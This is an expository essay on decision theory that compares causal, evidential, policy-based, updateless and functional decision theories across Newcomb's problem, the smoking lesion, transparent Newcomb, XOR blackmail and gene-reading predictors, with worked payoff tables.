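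Greene tests theories because he thinks rationality shouldn't be a handicap. Among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, he expects the most rational to do best. A two-boxer may complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, but Greene replies that it rewards people it expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. He would disregard a demon that killed people for believing in CDT, just as a pharmacist would disregard a trial in which somebody poisoned all the patients who took the real drug. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction. They imagine a predictor that enriches only people who choose the alphabetically first option, and agree that the success of "alphabetical decision theory" there would prove nothing.

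This is a good defence of Newcomb's problem as a fair test of decision theories, but it does not show that the best theory to have is also the best guide to each act. Greene himself says that people who judge rationality by the effects of acts should accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off, and a committed two-boxer can accept this without contradiction.

An experiment on decision theories also needs a starting time, and earlier philosophers with similar arguments had trouble choosing one. David Gauthier proposed in the 1980s that a person should carry out a plan if, at some earlier time, adopting it was best. In Newcomb's problem, this favours one-boxing if the earlier time is before the prediction and two-boxing if it is after, and he did not specify which. Edward McClennen chose the time when the person actually made a resolution. But in the usual story the woman first hears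 of the predictor when she sees the boxes, so she has made no resolution, and by McClennen's rule she takes both.

Christopher Meacham avoided the need for a resolution by asking what a person would have bound herself to do before she had any evidence. Greene objects that the person would then have to estimate the probability, q, that the prediction is still to come. If the predictor is nearly perfect, a strategy of one-boxing gains about q × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is worth adopting only if q is above 0.001. Nobody knows what probability a person with no evidence should give to being alive before a particular date.

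Greene starts the experiment when the agent can first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made its prediction before she was born, no theory she adopts can influence that prediction, however accurate the predictor is. Greene writes that comparing one-boxers with two-boxers in that case would test whatever produced them, not their rationality as decision-makers. Premise 1 then gives her no reason to one-box.

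The policy argument is hardest to accept when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the woman can see the million. Taking both boxes gives her $1,001,000, and leaving the $1,000 gains her nothing. Yet the people who usually find the million are those whose theory tells them to leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million. Greene and Barnett therefore recommend taking one box. CDT and EDT both recommend taking two, and Greene notes that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called one-boxers in this version "insane". Anyone who agrees with Arntzenius has a reason to reject premise 2, because the premise applies whether or not she can see inside the box.

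### The causal reply

Followers of CDT can accept every result of the experiments on decision theories. James Joyce, one of the theory's main defenders, presents Newcomb's problem in a way that makes their position easier to appreciate. A psychologist stops you on your way to the bank on Monday and offers you a $1,000 bill. Last Friday he predicted whether you would take it. He put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse, and nothing if he expected you to accept.

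You will have N, the amount he deposited, if you refuse the bill and N + $1,000 if you accept it. You don't know N, but you know that refusing won't increase it. As Barnett explains Joyce's argument, this belief is part of how the problem is defined, and a person who refused the money would be acting against it. Comparing rich refusers with poor accepters leaves the belief out, because it treats your options as $1,000,000 and $1,000 when they are N and N + $1,000. Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper, likewise held that two-boxers end up poor because they never had the chance to take a million.

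A follower of CDT can still want to be a one-boxer. If you heard about the psychologist on Thursday, Joyce would agree that you should try to become someone who refuses the bill, since the change would cause a deposit on Friday. By Monday, refusing only loses you $1,000, so you should accept the money whatever type of person you are. This advice is consistent because the two choices have different effects.

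Yudkowsky objects that people who decide to one-box when they are in front of the boxes have collected the million as reliably as those who bound themselves beforehand. A causal theorist will say that only the early deciders caused the money to be there. Yudkowsky thinks a theory of choice should take account of the outcome and not this distinction, but he grants that he has not yet made the case for judging by outcomes alone. Without that case, his objection assumes what the causal theorist denies.

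The causal theorist can also point to situations where it is plainly rational to make oneself irrational. Barnett discusses one from Derek Parfit, who took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe, and may kill the whole family even if he does. The man takes a drug that makes him crazy for a while, so that threats and torture no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but Parfit describes what the man does under its influence as irrational. If Parfit is right, premise 2 is false.

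Barnett replies that these later acts belong to the best available plan and are therefore rational too. Part of the plan is that the man will not write down the robber's license plate number, which gives the robber less reason to kill him. Barnett accepts the strange consequence that a policy-based agent would still not write it down after the robber had left, even if the family had somehow survived without the drug. By then, not writing it down would protect nobody and would only help the robber escape.

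Cases that embarrass the causal side are also easy to find. Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* introduces Professor Causey, who works in a building where the electrical outlets scan people's brains. If the scan predicts that someone will touch an outlet, they get a shock if they touch it and a slightly worse one if they don't. If it predicts that they won't, they get no shock, and the outlet plays a pleasant tune if they touch it. Touching is better either way, so Causey touches every outlet he passes and gets a shock each time, while visitors who walk past get none. Elga notes that a causal theorist may blame Causey for failing to become a different sort of person, or for continuing to work there, without blaming CDT for what he does at each outlet.

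A policy-based agent would leave the outlets alone, which many readers will find sensible. But the play has another scene, in which Professor Evidentia must decide whether to give a visitor, Ms. Neutra, one painful shock. Last week a machine predicted Evidentia's decision. If it predicted that she would refrain, it gave Neutra 20 shocks then, and if it predicted that she would go ahead, it did nothing. Neutra remembers what happened and begs Evidentia not to shock her. Evidentia reasons as EDT recommends and prepares to give the shock.

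Barnett's theory gives the same advice, since a policy of shocking causes the machine to leave Neutra alone and reduces her expected shocks from about 20 to about one. Elga thinks that the outlets and the machine present the same choice apart from "window dressing", and that our intuitions about at least one of them must be wrong. People who like premise 2 because it makes them rich in Newcomb's problem would have to follow it here too, and hurt someone who knows that the shock will do her no good.

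### Was the decision already made?

Spohn tries to reach one-boxing without giving up CDT. He had been a firm two-boxer since 1976, but came to feel that complaining about rewards for irrationality sounded self-pitying. He proposes that the decision is the common cause of the prediction and the act. By "decision" he means the whole state of mind, including beliefs and desires, that leads to an intention. If the woman's decision causes the prediction, then by ordinary causal reasoning she should decide to take one box.

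Eells had drawn a similar graph in which an unknown earlier factor influenced both the prediction and the decision. In that graph, the decision comes too late to affect the box, and two-boxing is better. Spohn replaces the unknown factor with the decision, so the decision has to exist before the prediction. Yet the woman may never have thought about the problem until she saw the boxes. Spohn answers that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along and only discover this when she deliberates, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before anybody asks them. He admits that this may be a weak part of his account, but thinks it is the only weak part.

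He also applies the idea to smoking. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, he would smoke, as other causal theorists would. But he also imagines a case where the desire itself causes cancer, by a route that doesn't involve smoking. In that case, he says, a rational person should not smoke, because she should not even have the desire. This advice helps her only if she can get rid of the desire or could have kept it from arising. Refusing a cigarette she still wants would not lower her risk. By causal standards, one-boxing in front of the boxes is just as useless unless the agent's decision was already in place before the predictor looked.

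Neal objects that this conflicts with common sense, since people can reconsider a view and come to the opposite conclusion. He means that they are free in the ordinary sense to think again, not that their choices are undetermined. He insists on time to think after the boxes are filled because earlier thinking might have influenced the prediction.

A good predictor must foresee most changes of mind, however, or it would not be right 99% of the time. Suppose a woman favours one-boxing when the predictor examines her, then reads Lewis while she waits, is persuaded, and takes both boxes. The predictor might have known that the book would be in the room and that she was the sort of person it would convince. It could then have predicted her choice correctly from her openness to the argument, although she had not yet decided to take both boxes and would have sincerely denied that she ever would.

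So an accurate prediction requires an earlier cause of her decision, not the decision itself. Eells left that cause unnamed, and Barnett calls it the policy. Barnett suspects that the policy-based theory and Spohn's are equivalent, but if the decision comes after the prediction, Spohn can no longer use ordinary CDT to recommend one-boxing. He would need to explain why a woman deciding now should reason as though she were choosing her earlier state, and premise 2 is one possible explanation.

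### Where to intervene

The disagreement can be put in terms of the point at which each view intervenes.

| View | What it varies | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | The act | Two-boxing | Smoking |
| Spohn | The decision, as a cause of both act and prediction | One-boxing | Smoking |
| Barnett | The policy | One-boxing | Smoking |
| Greene | The decision theory | One-boxing | Smoking |

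A person could hold that we should judge both policies and acts as rational or irrational, each by its own effects. On this view, a woman who leaves the $1,000 behind because she has long been a one-boxer has a rational policy but acts irrationally. She can't avoid the conflict by keeping the policy and taking both boxes, because someone who would take both boxes doesn't have the policy.

This would explain why the arguments for one-boxing and two-boxing can both seem sound. It also lets someone accept everything the policy test implies about what kind of person to be and still agree with Joyce about what to do on Monday. But the woman in front of the boxes has to take either one box or both, and judging her policy and her act separately doesn't settle which judgement she should follow.

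## Policy selection and updateless decision theories

Several decision theories avoid that conflict by judging acts only as parts of policies. A follower of such a theory works out which policy is best and does what it prescribes, even when the boxes are already in front of her. Barnett's theory, for example, recommends both one-boxing and smoking. Other theories of this kind also favour one-boxing, but some versions favour abstaining from smoking, so switching from acts to policies is not enough to separate the two problems.

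### Choosing a response to every observation

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a program. The agent is artificial, knows its own source code, and receives all its memories and observations as input. For each output it could return, it works out what would follow anywhere in the world. If a predictor has run a copy of the program on the same input, a different output would also mean a different prediction. This is also true if the predictor runs a different program that always returns the same answers.

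*Timeline of decision theory* notes that Dai's post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT). The name refers to an unusual way of handling evidence, which Dai illustrated with counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, a reliable predictor asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates in the ordinary way gives tails a probability of zero and keeps its money. Dai's agent still counts both outcomes. A policy of paying leaves it with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. It therefore pays, even after seeing heads.

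Such an agent still learns from experience. In another of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to estimate the chance that the next ball drawn will be red. A policy can specify a different estimate after each sequence of draws, and the best policy always gives the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as ordinary updating does.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out two versions of the theory. In the original version, the agent takes the input it has received and looks for the best output:

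EU(Y) = sum over histories E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

X is the input, Y is a possible output, and U(E) is the utility of E, a complete history of the world. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would occur if the program returned Y on input X.

This version can go wrong when copies of an agent need to do different things. Suppose two copies sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2. Each must press button A or button B, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only what to do in its own room may find the buttons equally good. If both copies break ties in favour of A, they lose. In February 2010 Dai corrected the flaw by having the agent rank whole maps from inputs to outputs:

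EU(f) = sum over histories E of M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a map that is certain to win the prize, such as "press A in room 1 and B in room 2". The agent finds the best map before looking at its input, then takes the action the map gives for that input. The Alignment Forum entry *Updateless Decision Theory* likewise defines the theory as following the best mapping from observations to actions across the possible histories of the world.

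In Newcomb's problem, the woman sees nothing that distinguishes a full box from an empty one, so she has only two maps to compare. The prediction depends on what her program returns, so M gives a full box a probability of 0.99 under one-boxing and 0.01 under two-boxing. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. But the lesion arises from a biological process that does not run her program or anything equivalent to it. If M gives the lesion a probability of 20% under both maps, smoking is worth 795,000 and abstaining 794,000, so she smokes.

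The 20% figure does not follow from the formula alone. Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies M, and left open how to build it. If that intuition treated her output as a symptom of the lesion, the probabilities would be different, and abstaining could be the better choice under the formula.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reached a similar theory through a dispute about commitment. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had described cases in which standard decision theory leads people to disaster through a series of individually sensible choices. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth eating whatever else she does, but she will be expelled from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Eve could avoid expulsion if she were able to bind herself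 to stop, so Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed her inability to bind herself rather than the theory.

Meacham was unconvinced. A person who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and her success there is no defence of the advice a theory gives to someone without those options. He pointed out that it would be possible to advise people to do what they *would have* bound themselves to do. His "cohesive decision theory" scores comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem a person might face:

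CoEU(strategy) = sum over worlds w of ic(w : strategy) × iu(w)

The letters iu stand for the person's initial utilities, and ic stands for her initial credences, the probabilities she gives to possible worlds before she has evidence. The colon in ic(w : strategy) is a placeholder that the evidential and causal versions interpret differently. In the evidential version, the expression is the probability of world w given that she follows the strategy, and in the causal version, it is the probability that w would result if she followed it.

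The evidential version of Meacham's theory recommends one-boxing, because a strategy of one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full. The causal version also recommends it if the strategy can influence the prediction. But Meacham notes that an agent who follows CDT and was born after the predictor acted would take both boxes even if she could bind herself to a choice, since no commitment of hers could affect the prediction. The causal version would therefore also recommend two-boxing in that case.

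In the smoking lesion problem, the causal version recommends smoking because no strategy causes or prevents the lesion. The evidential version's recommendation depends on whether the lesion influences a person's strategy or only her desires.

### When a policy is bad news

Suppose first that the lesion affects how people decide, so that 90% of carriers have a policy of smoking, compared with 10% of everyone else. Barnett pointed out that a policy is then as good a sign of the lesion as the act is. Scoring policies by conditional probability therefore leads to the same advice as EDT.

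An agent who scores policies by conditional probability will choose not to smoke even if she evaluates the policies before observing anything, as long as she knows how the lesion works. Being updateless stops her observations from changing how she ranks the policies, but here adopting a policy of smoking is itself evidence that she has the lesion.

Now suppose the lesion affects only desires. All 2,600 present smokers like cigarettes, and nobody else does. A strategy can specify an action for each set of desires, so we can compare "smoke if you like cigarettes" with "abstain even if you like them". Carriers are no more likely than anyone else to have either strategy. The lesion affects whether they like cigarettes, and so which part of their strategy applies. The chance of having the lesion is 20% under both strategies, but "smoke if you like cigarettes" is worth 260 more on average because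 26% of people get a pleasure worth 1,000.

| How the agent scores policies | Chance of the lesion with a smoking policy | Chance with an abstaining policy | Value of smoking policy | Value of abstaining policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By conditional probability, if the lesion influences policies | 69% | 2.7% | about 312,500 | about 963,500 |
| By conditional probability, if the lesion influences only desires | 20% | 20% | 794,260 | 794,000 |
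| By what the policy causes | 20% | 20% | 795,000 | 794,000 |

The middle row is related to the tickle defence, but it doesn't require the woman to notice her desire before she chooses a strategy. It does require her strategy to depend on her desires when she acts, and she can't follow such a strategy if they are still hidden from her then.

So a follower of an updateless theory is sure to smoke only if she has some other reason to ignore the link between her policy and the lesion. In Barnett's theory, the reason is that the policy doesn't cause the lesion. Functional decision theory (FDT) uses a wider notion of dependence than causation, but the lesion doesn't depend on her policy in that sense either.

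### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares think of a decision as the output of a mathematical function from beliefs and goals to acts. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on it. For example, working calculators in Paris and Tokyo will show the same answer to the same sum, although neither influences the other. Their colours are not connected in this way, even if both are pink, because buying a green calculator in Paris instead would not change the colour of the one in Tokyo.

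Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down what the Paris calculator shows, the note depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Subjunctive dependence also holds between the woman and a predictor with an accurate model of her, because the woman and the model both compute the output of her decision function.

The theory's formula resembles a formula for CDT in which the agent intervenes on her act:

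CDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(act = a), observation = x)

FDT: choose the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

E(V | …) is the expected value of the outcome, P represents the agent's beliefs, and G is a graph of what depends on what. For a follower of FDT, the graph includes mathematical as well as causal dependence. She intervenes on the output of her function, whereas a follower of CDT intervenes on her bodily act. She also doesn't condition on her observation x. Instead, she uses x to identify which output she is choosing, namely the one her function gives when it receives x.

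In Newcomb's problem, setting an agent's output to "one box" changes both what she does and what the predictor's model of her does. One-boxing therefore does much better than two-boxing, as it does under UDT. The agent can accept that no signal travels back in time to the predictor, but she does not consider cases where her decision changes and an accurate model of it stays the same.

The smoking lesion takes more work to formalise, because the lesion affects what the agent wants and FDT takes her goals as part of its input. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that people with the lesion gain 1,000 from smoking and people without it lose 1. Neither can tell which tastes she has. There are then two decision functions, one for each set of tastes, and an agent with the lesion chooses only the output of hers. If a fifth of people have the lesion and those without it don't smoke, she reckons:

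- Smoking: 0.2 × 11,000 + 0.8 × 990,000 = 794,200
- Abstaining: 0.2 × 10,000 + 0.8 × 990,000 = 794,000

The chance of the lesion is 20% in both lines because the lesion doesn't depend on what her function returns. She smokes for an expected gain of 200, which is the pleasure of smoking multiplied by the probability that this function controls her.

The two authors call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, even though it favours their theory. Like Demski, they note that the correlation would disappear in a population that followed EDT. To make the correlation accurate, the agent would have to live among people who decide in some other way without knowing that they do.

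### One function and many people

A follower of UDT or FDT considers a change in her own policy and in whatever depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, only her act and the prediction of it change. Under the universal test, everyone's policy changes, but the recommended choice is the same because the contents of each player's opaque box depend only on that player's policy.

The difference matters in the prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a player whose partner, in a separate room, is her psychological twin and reasons exactly as she does. Changing the output of her function therefore changes what both of them do. She compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection and cooperates. A follower of CDT defects because her act has no effect in the other room.

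A follower of FDT defects if the twin is replaced by a stranger whose choice does not depend on her function, because defecting gains her an extra $1,000 whatever the stranger does. The universal test gives the same answer for the stranger as for the twin, since universal cooperation pays equally well in both cases. FDT would give the same answer as the universal test about strangers only in a population where everybody's choice depended on the same function.

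One can build an updateless theory that comes closer to the universal test. In a footnote, Meacham suggests that one might want to coordinate different people's acts as his theory coordinates one person's acts at different times. He begins to formulate such a rule with "global" strategies, which assign a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. An agent who chose by ranking global strategies could find a reason to cooperate with a stranger, because she would be evaluating the stranger's strategy along with hers. But she would be supposing a change in the stranger that her own decision neither causes nor indicates.

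### When the woman can see the million

In transparent Newcomb, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in its box only if it expects the woman to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full. A policy now has to say what she does if the box is full and what she does if it is empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the four possible policies have these values:

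| If she sees a full box | If she sees an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes both | $990,010 |
| Takes one | Takes one | $990,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $11,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | $10,010 |

UDT and FDT recommend the policy in the top row. Under that policy, a woman who sees the million leaves the $1,000 behind, as Greene and Barnett also recommend. CDT and EDT recommend taking both, and a reliable predictor foresees this and usually leaves the box empty.

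EDT therefore gives people a reason to avoid information. If a follower of EDT could arrange beforehand to wear a blindfold, she would take one box, and the predictor would foresee this. She could then expect $990,000 instead of $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a serious defect, since a follower of FDT does not need the blindfold.

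The paper also compares the case with Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds a woman dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 when they reach the city. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once the woman is safe, she gains nothing by paying, so someone who follows CDT or EDT would keep the money. The driver therefore rarely rescues such people. Paying in the city corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind after seeing the million, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. The paper suggests that this is because death in the desert is vivid, or because people feel they owe the driver something. If the sense of debt is the reason, the hitchhiker case lends little support to one-boxing, because the woman with the boxes owes the predictor nothing.

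In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls two-boxing the rational choice in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, even though almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. He traces the disagreement to different standards of success. FDT's proponents judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the person who has it, while a follower of CDT compares the options open to her now.

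### A letter about termites

Another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, called XOR blackmail, separates updateless reasoning from EDT in the opposite direction. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it does and forecasts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: either she has no termites and would pay, or she has termites and would refuse. The letter explains all this. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

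When the letter arrives, EDT recommends paying, because given the letter, paying means she has no termites and costs her $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, since paying is still better news however well she knows herself.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor makes no mistakes. Among 10,000 homeowners, 100 have termites, regardless of how anyone would respond to a letter. If all 10,000 would pay, the predictor writes to the 9,900 without termites. If all 10,000 would refuse, it writes only to the 100 with termites.

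- Paying: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 lost on average
- Refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 lost on average

In XOR blackmail, a policy of paying costs an extra $990 and changes only who gets letters. CDT and FDT both recommend refusing, CDT because any termites were there before the act and FDT because their presence doesn't depend on the homeowner's decision function. The universal test groups XOR blackmail with the smoking lesion, since the number of infested houses is the same whether everyone pays or everyone refuses.

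In XOR blackmail, unlike in the smoking lesion, an agent who scores policies by conditional probability can get the right answer just by being updateless. Before any letter arrives, a policy of paying is no evidence about termites, so the chance of termites is 1% whether or not she adopts it. The misleading link between paying and termites appears only after she conditions on the letter, which an updateless agent doesn't do.

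The verdict would change if the predictor put termites in the houses of people it expected to refuse. A policy of paying would then cost $1,000 and keep the house free of termites, just as a policy of one-boxing gets the opaque box filled. UDT and FDT would both recommend paying, and the case would pass the universal test.

The table compares the advice of four views with the policies that do best when everyone adopts them. "Updateless EDT" means scoring policies by conditional probability before making any observations. Its entry for smoking assumes that the lesion influences policies.

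| | CDT | EDT | Updateless EDT | FDT | Universal change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Dilemma with a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Dilemma with an unconnected stranger | Defect | Depends on the evidence | Depends on the evidence | Defect | Cooperate |
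| Transparent Newcomb, full box | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

FDT differs from the universal test only on whether to cooperate with a stranger. It is the better fit for anyone who wants a theory that recommends one-boxing and smoking but not cooperating with everybody. But its advice depends on the standpoint from which to judge a policy and on what would be different if a function had another output, and its supporters have not fully worked out either.

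### Which standpoint?

In counterfactual mugging, paying looks good before the coin lands and bad afterwards. A variant replaces the coin with a digit of pi, so that the predictor asks for $100 if the digit is odd and may pay $10,000 if it is even. The woman knows that the digit is odd. To approve of paying, she has to judge the policy as if she knew about the predictor's offer but not the digit. She may never have been in that position, since she might have learned the digit years before she heard of the predictor.

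The choice of standpoint can reverse the advice. If q is the probability that the digit is odd, a policy of paying has an expected gain of (1 − q) × $10,000 and an expected cost of q × $100, so it is worthwhile only if q is below about 99%. From a standpoint of complete ignorance, q is 50% and she should pay. If the standpoint includes knowledge of the digit, or a memory of it that is more than about 99% reliable, she should refuse.

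Meacham considers several ways to fix the standpoint. One is to use the credences a person actually started life with, but he finds that arbitrary. It would also tie her to the judgement of someone who knew very little. He prefers the credences she *ought* to have if she had no evidence. Some philosophers think only one set of these is reasonable, but others think people may differ, in which case two people with the same evidence might get different advice. Meacham also mentions using the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation.

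The universal test stipulates that the policy changes before the prediction is made and before the lesion forms. That is enough to compare two populations, but a woman deciding what to do needs a reason to deliberate from that earlier point rather than from what she knows now.

William MacAskill devised a case called Bomb to show how much this can require of her. She must take one of two boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free, but a predictor put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right. The predictor is wrong once in 10^24 times. In a note, it tells her that it expected her to take Right and so put a bomb in Left. FDT recommends Left. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left even after reading such a note saves $100 almost every time and kills her once in 10^24 times, which is worth it unless she values her life at more than $10^26. But now that she has read the note,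 following the policy means that she will burn to death to save $100.

Defenders of FDT reply that its policy nearly always wins, and that this is a rare case in which it loses. They compare the predictor to an extortionist who attacks only firms that it expects to pay. A firm that never pays will seldom be attacked, though it will suffer badly if the extortionist misjudges it. They add that whether to carry out a costly commitment after it has failed to deter anyone is an old question in game theory, and that accurate predictors merely bring it into decision theory. This reply explains why the policy is attractive, but it gives the woman with the note a reason to take Left only if she already accepts that the best policy determines the rational act.

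### If the function had another output

A function that returns "one box" for a given input could not have returned "two boxes" for the same input. So a follower of FDT has to suppose something mathematically impossible whenever she evaluates an option she will not take. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. Their formula takes as given a graph of what would change with the function's output, and they don't know how to construct that graph in general.

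Yudkowsky and Soares believe the difficulty of reasoning from impossible suppositions is technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from a conjecture before anyone knows whether it is true. The comparison works best while an agent is still undecided. But they also say that an intelligent follower of FDT will be almost certain that she one-boxes, and she still has to ask what would happen if she didn't. They considered having her imagine that she used a different function, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor modelled the function she actually has and she must still imagine that model giving a different answer. Schwarz objects that CDT doesn't face this difficulty, since the versions developed by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't require impossible suppositions to evaluate ordinary options.

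A 2026 exchange on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum focused on this point. The critic described a predictor whose program resembles the woman's decision function but is not identical to it, and asked whether the program would have returned a different forecast if her function had returned "two boxes". The critic thought there was no fact of the matter, which would leave FDT without advice even in Newcomb's problem.

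One could try to answer with conditional probabilities, asking how likely each forecast is given that her function returns "two boxes". The critic pointed out that this turns FDT into updateless EDT and brings back the advice to abstain from smoking. Restricting the theory to evidence about other algorithms doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an algorithm checks each person for the lesion, harms the health of those who have it and makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking is now evidence about what an algorithm did, so the amended theory recommends abstaining, even though abstaining still protects nobody.

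The defender, a published decision theorist, replied with a more modest version of the theory. An agent who follows it starts with CDT's recommendation, then looks for a process whose inputs and outputs, once relabelled, match those of her own decision-making. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every answer matches an ordinary one, so she needn't decide whether the two run "the same" algorithm. She departs from CDT only when she can confirm such a match and gain by acting on it. The matching process is a simulation of her in Newcomb's problem and a copy of her in the prisoner's dilemma. The smoking lesion provides no match, so she smokes.

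This version gives clear advice about simulations and copies, but the advice depends on what each agent can discover. The defender accepts that two agents who differ in their ability to find matches may rightly choose differently, and that an agent who finds none should follow CDT. This version does less to remove the original difficulty, because a match between past outputs is only a correlation unless it would persist if the agent decided differently. The defender says a gene doesn't count because we would need to see the gene change with the agent's decision. So to apply the theory, the agent must already know what would stay the same if her policy changed, and applying the universal test requires the same knowledge.

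## Predictors that read genes, groups or past averages

Universal one-boxing fills almost every box if the predictor uses an accurate model of each person. But the usual statement of Newcomb's problem gives only the predictor's record, and a predictor could have a good record for other reasons, such as reading a gene that most two-boxers carry or finding out how other people choose. The effect of a policy change on the boxes depends on which method the predictor uses.

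The table compares three predictors in a population of 10,000. The last column gives the own-policy effect when everyone else takes both boxes.

| How the predictor works | Full boxes if everyone one-boxes | Full boxes if everyone two-boxes | Own-policy effect of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models each person's reasoning, with 99% accuracy | 9,900 | 100 | +979,000 |
| Reads a gene that half the population carries | 5,000 | 5,000 | −1,000 |
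| Surveys the population and makes one prediction for everybody | 10,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

### Reading a gene

Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 people carry a certain gene. Of the carriers, 4,950 take both boxes and 50 take one. Of the people without the gene, 4,950 take one box and 50 take both. The predictor looks only at the gene. It leaves the opaque box empty for carriers and fills it for everyone else, so it predicts correctly for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

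If everyone took one box and the predictor kept reading the gene in the same way, it would still fill 5,000 boxes. The carriers' boxes would be empty, and the predictor's accuracy would fall to 50%. If its accuracy somehow stayed at 99%, 9,900 boxes would be full.

| | Full boxes | Accuracy | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present behaviour | 5,000 | 99% | 500,500 |
| Everyone one-boxes, same method | 5,000 | 50% | 500,000 |
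| Everyone two-boxes, same method | 5,000 | 50% | 501,000 |
| Everyone one-boxes, same accuracy | 9,900 | 99% | 990,000 |
| Everyone two-boxes, same accuracy | 100 | 99% | 11,000 |

This version of Newcomb's problem fails the test if the predictor's method is held fixed, as the smoking lesion does. It passes if the accuracy is held fixed instead, but then 9,900 boxes could be full only if 4,900 carriers had never had the gene or the predictor had stopped using it. Holding the correlation fixed in the smoking lesion likewise requires there to be fewer carriers.

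The test requires the predictor's method to stay fixed, so the answer here is 5,000. But the usual wording of Newcomb's problem gives the predictor's accuracy without describing its method. Someone who hears only that the predictor is right 99% of the time can easily hold that figure fixed while imagining that everyone one-boxes, and conclude that everyone would be rich.

Neal requires the predictor to be equally accurate among one-boxers and two-boxers. The gene-reading predictor meets that requirement, but we still can't infer from its 99% accuracy how many boxes it would fill if people behaved differently.

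Pollock used a gene of this kind in 2010 to argue for taking both boxes. As Neal retells the argument, a genetic test can reveal which variant a person has, and therefore whether her box is full. Pollock thought it uncontroversial that she should take both boxes once she knew the result, whatever it was. He concluded that she should also take both without the test and shouldn't pay $500 for it. He added that a rational person will receive $501,000 on average if the two variants are equally common.

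That is the average if everyone takes both boxes and the prediction method stays fixed. People in that population take both boxes whichever variant they have, so the gene no longer predicts anything. Neal objects that a participant in a real Newcomb problem has to believe she will probably get only $1,000 if she takes both boxes. In the present population she should believe this, and two-boxers there average only $11,000.

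Ahmed disputes the inference from what the tested woman should choose to what the untested woman should choose. Before the test, her choice is evidence of which variant she has. Afterwards it gives her no new evidence, so she faces a different problem and may rationally choose differently. By the EDT formula, she should even refuse a free test, as long as asking for one is not evidence of either variant. If she refuses the test and takes one box, she can expect $990,000. If she takes the test, she will then take both boxes whatever the result, so beforehand she can expect only $501,000.

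Caspar Oesterheld had posed a similar case on LessWrong in *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*. A study shows that most people who take both boxes have a certain gene and that one-boxers lack it. The predictor looks at a person's DNA and fills the opaque box only if she doesn't have the gene. Oesterheld presumed that most readers would take one box, and asked how the case differed from the smoking lesion. The predictor does little more than set the payoff according to the gene, so one can leave it out of the causal diagram, which then has the same structure as the lesion case. He suspected that people choose to smoke in the lesion case because of some unstated assumption, such as that the smoker has already noticed an urge. Some readers replied that they would take both boxes here and one box in the original problem, because their decision could not affect their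 genes.

Wei Dai replied that it matters how the predictor learned which gene to look for, as Treutlein (2017) summarises in *Did EDT get it right all along?*. Suppose followers of updateless decision theory (UDT) share some harmless gene. If they take both boxes, a study of genes and choices will link the gene to two-boxing, and the predictor will leave their boxes empty. If they all commit to one box, the study will link the same gene to one-boxing, and the predictor will treat it as a sign of one-boxing. Dai regarded such a study as an indirect simulation of UDT.

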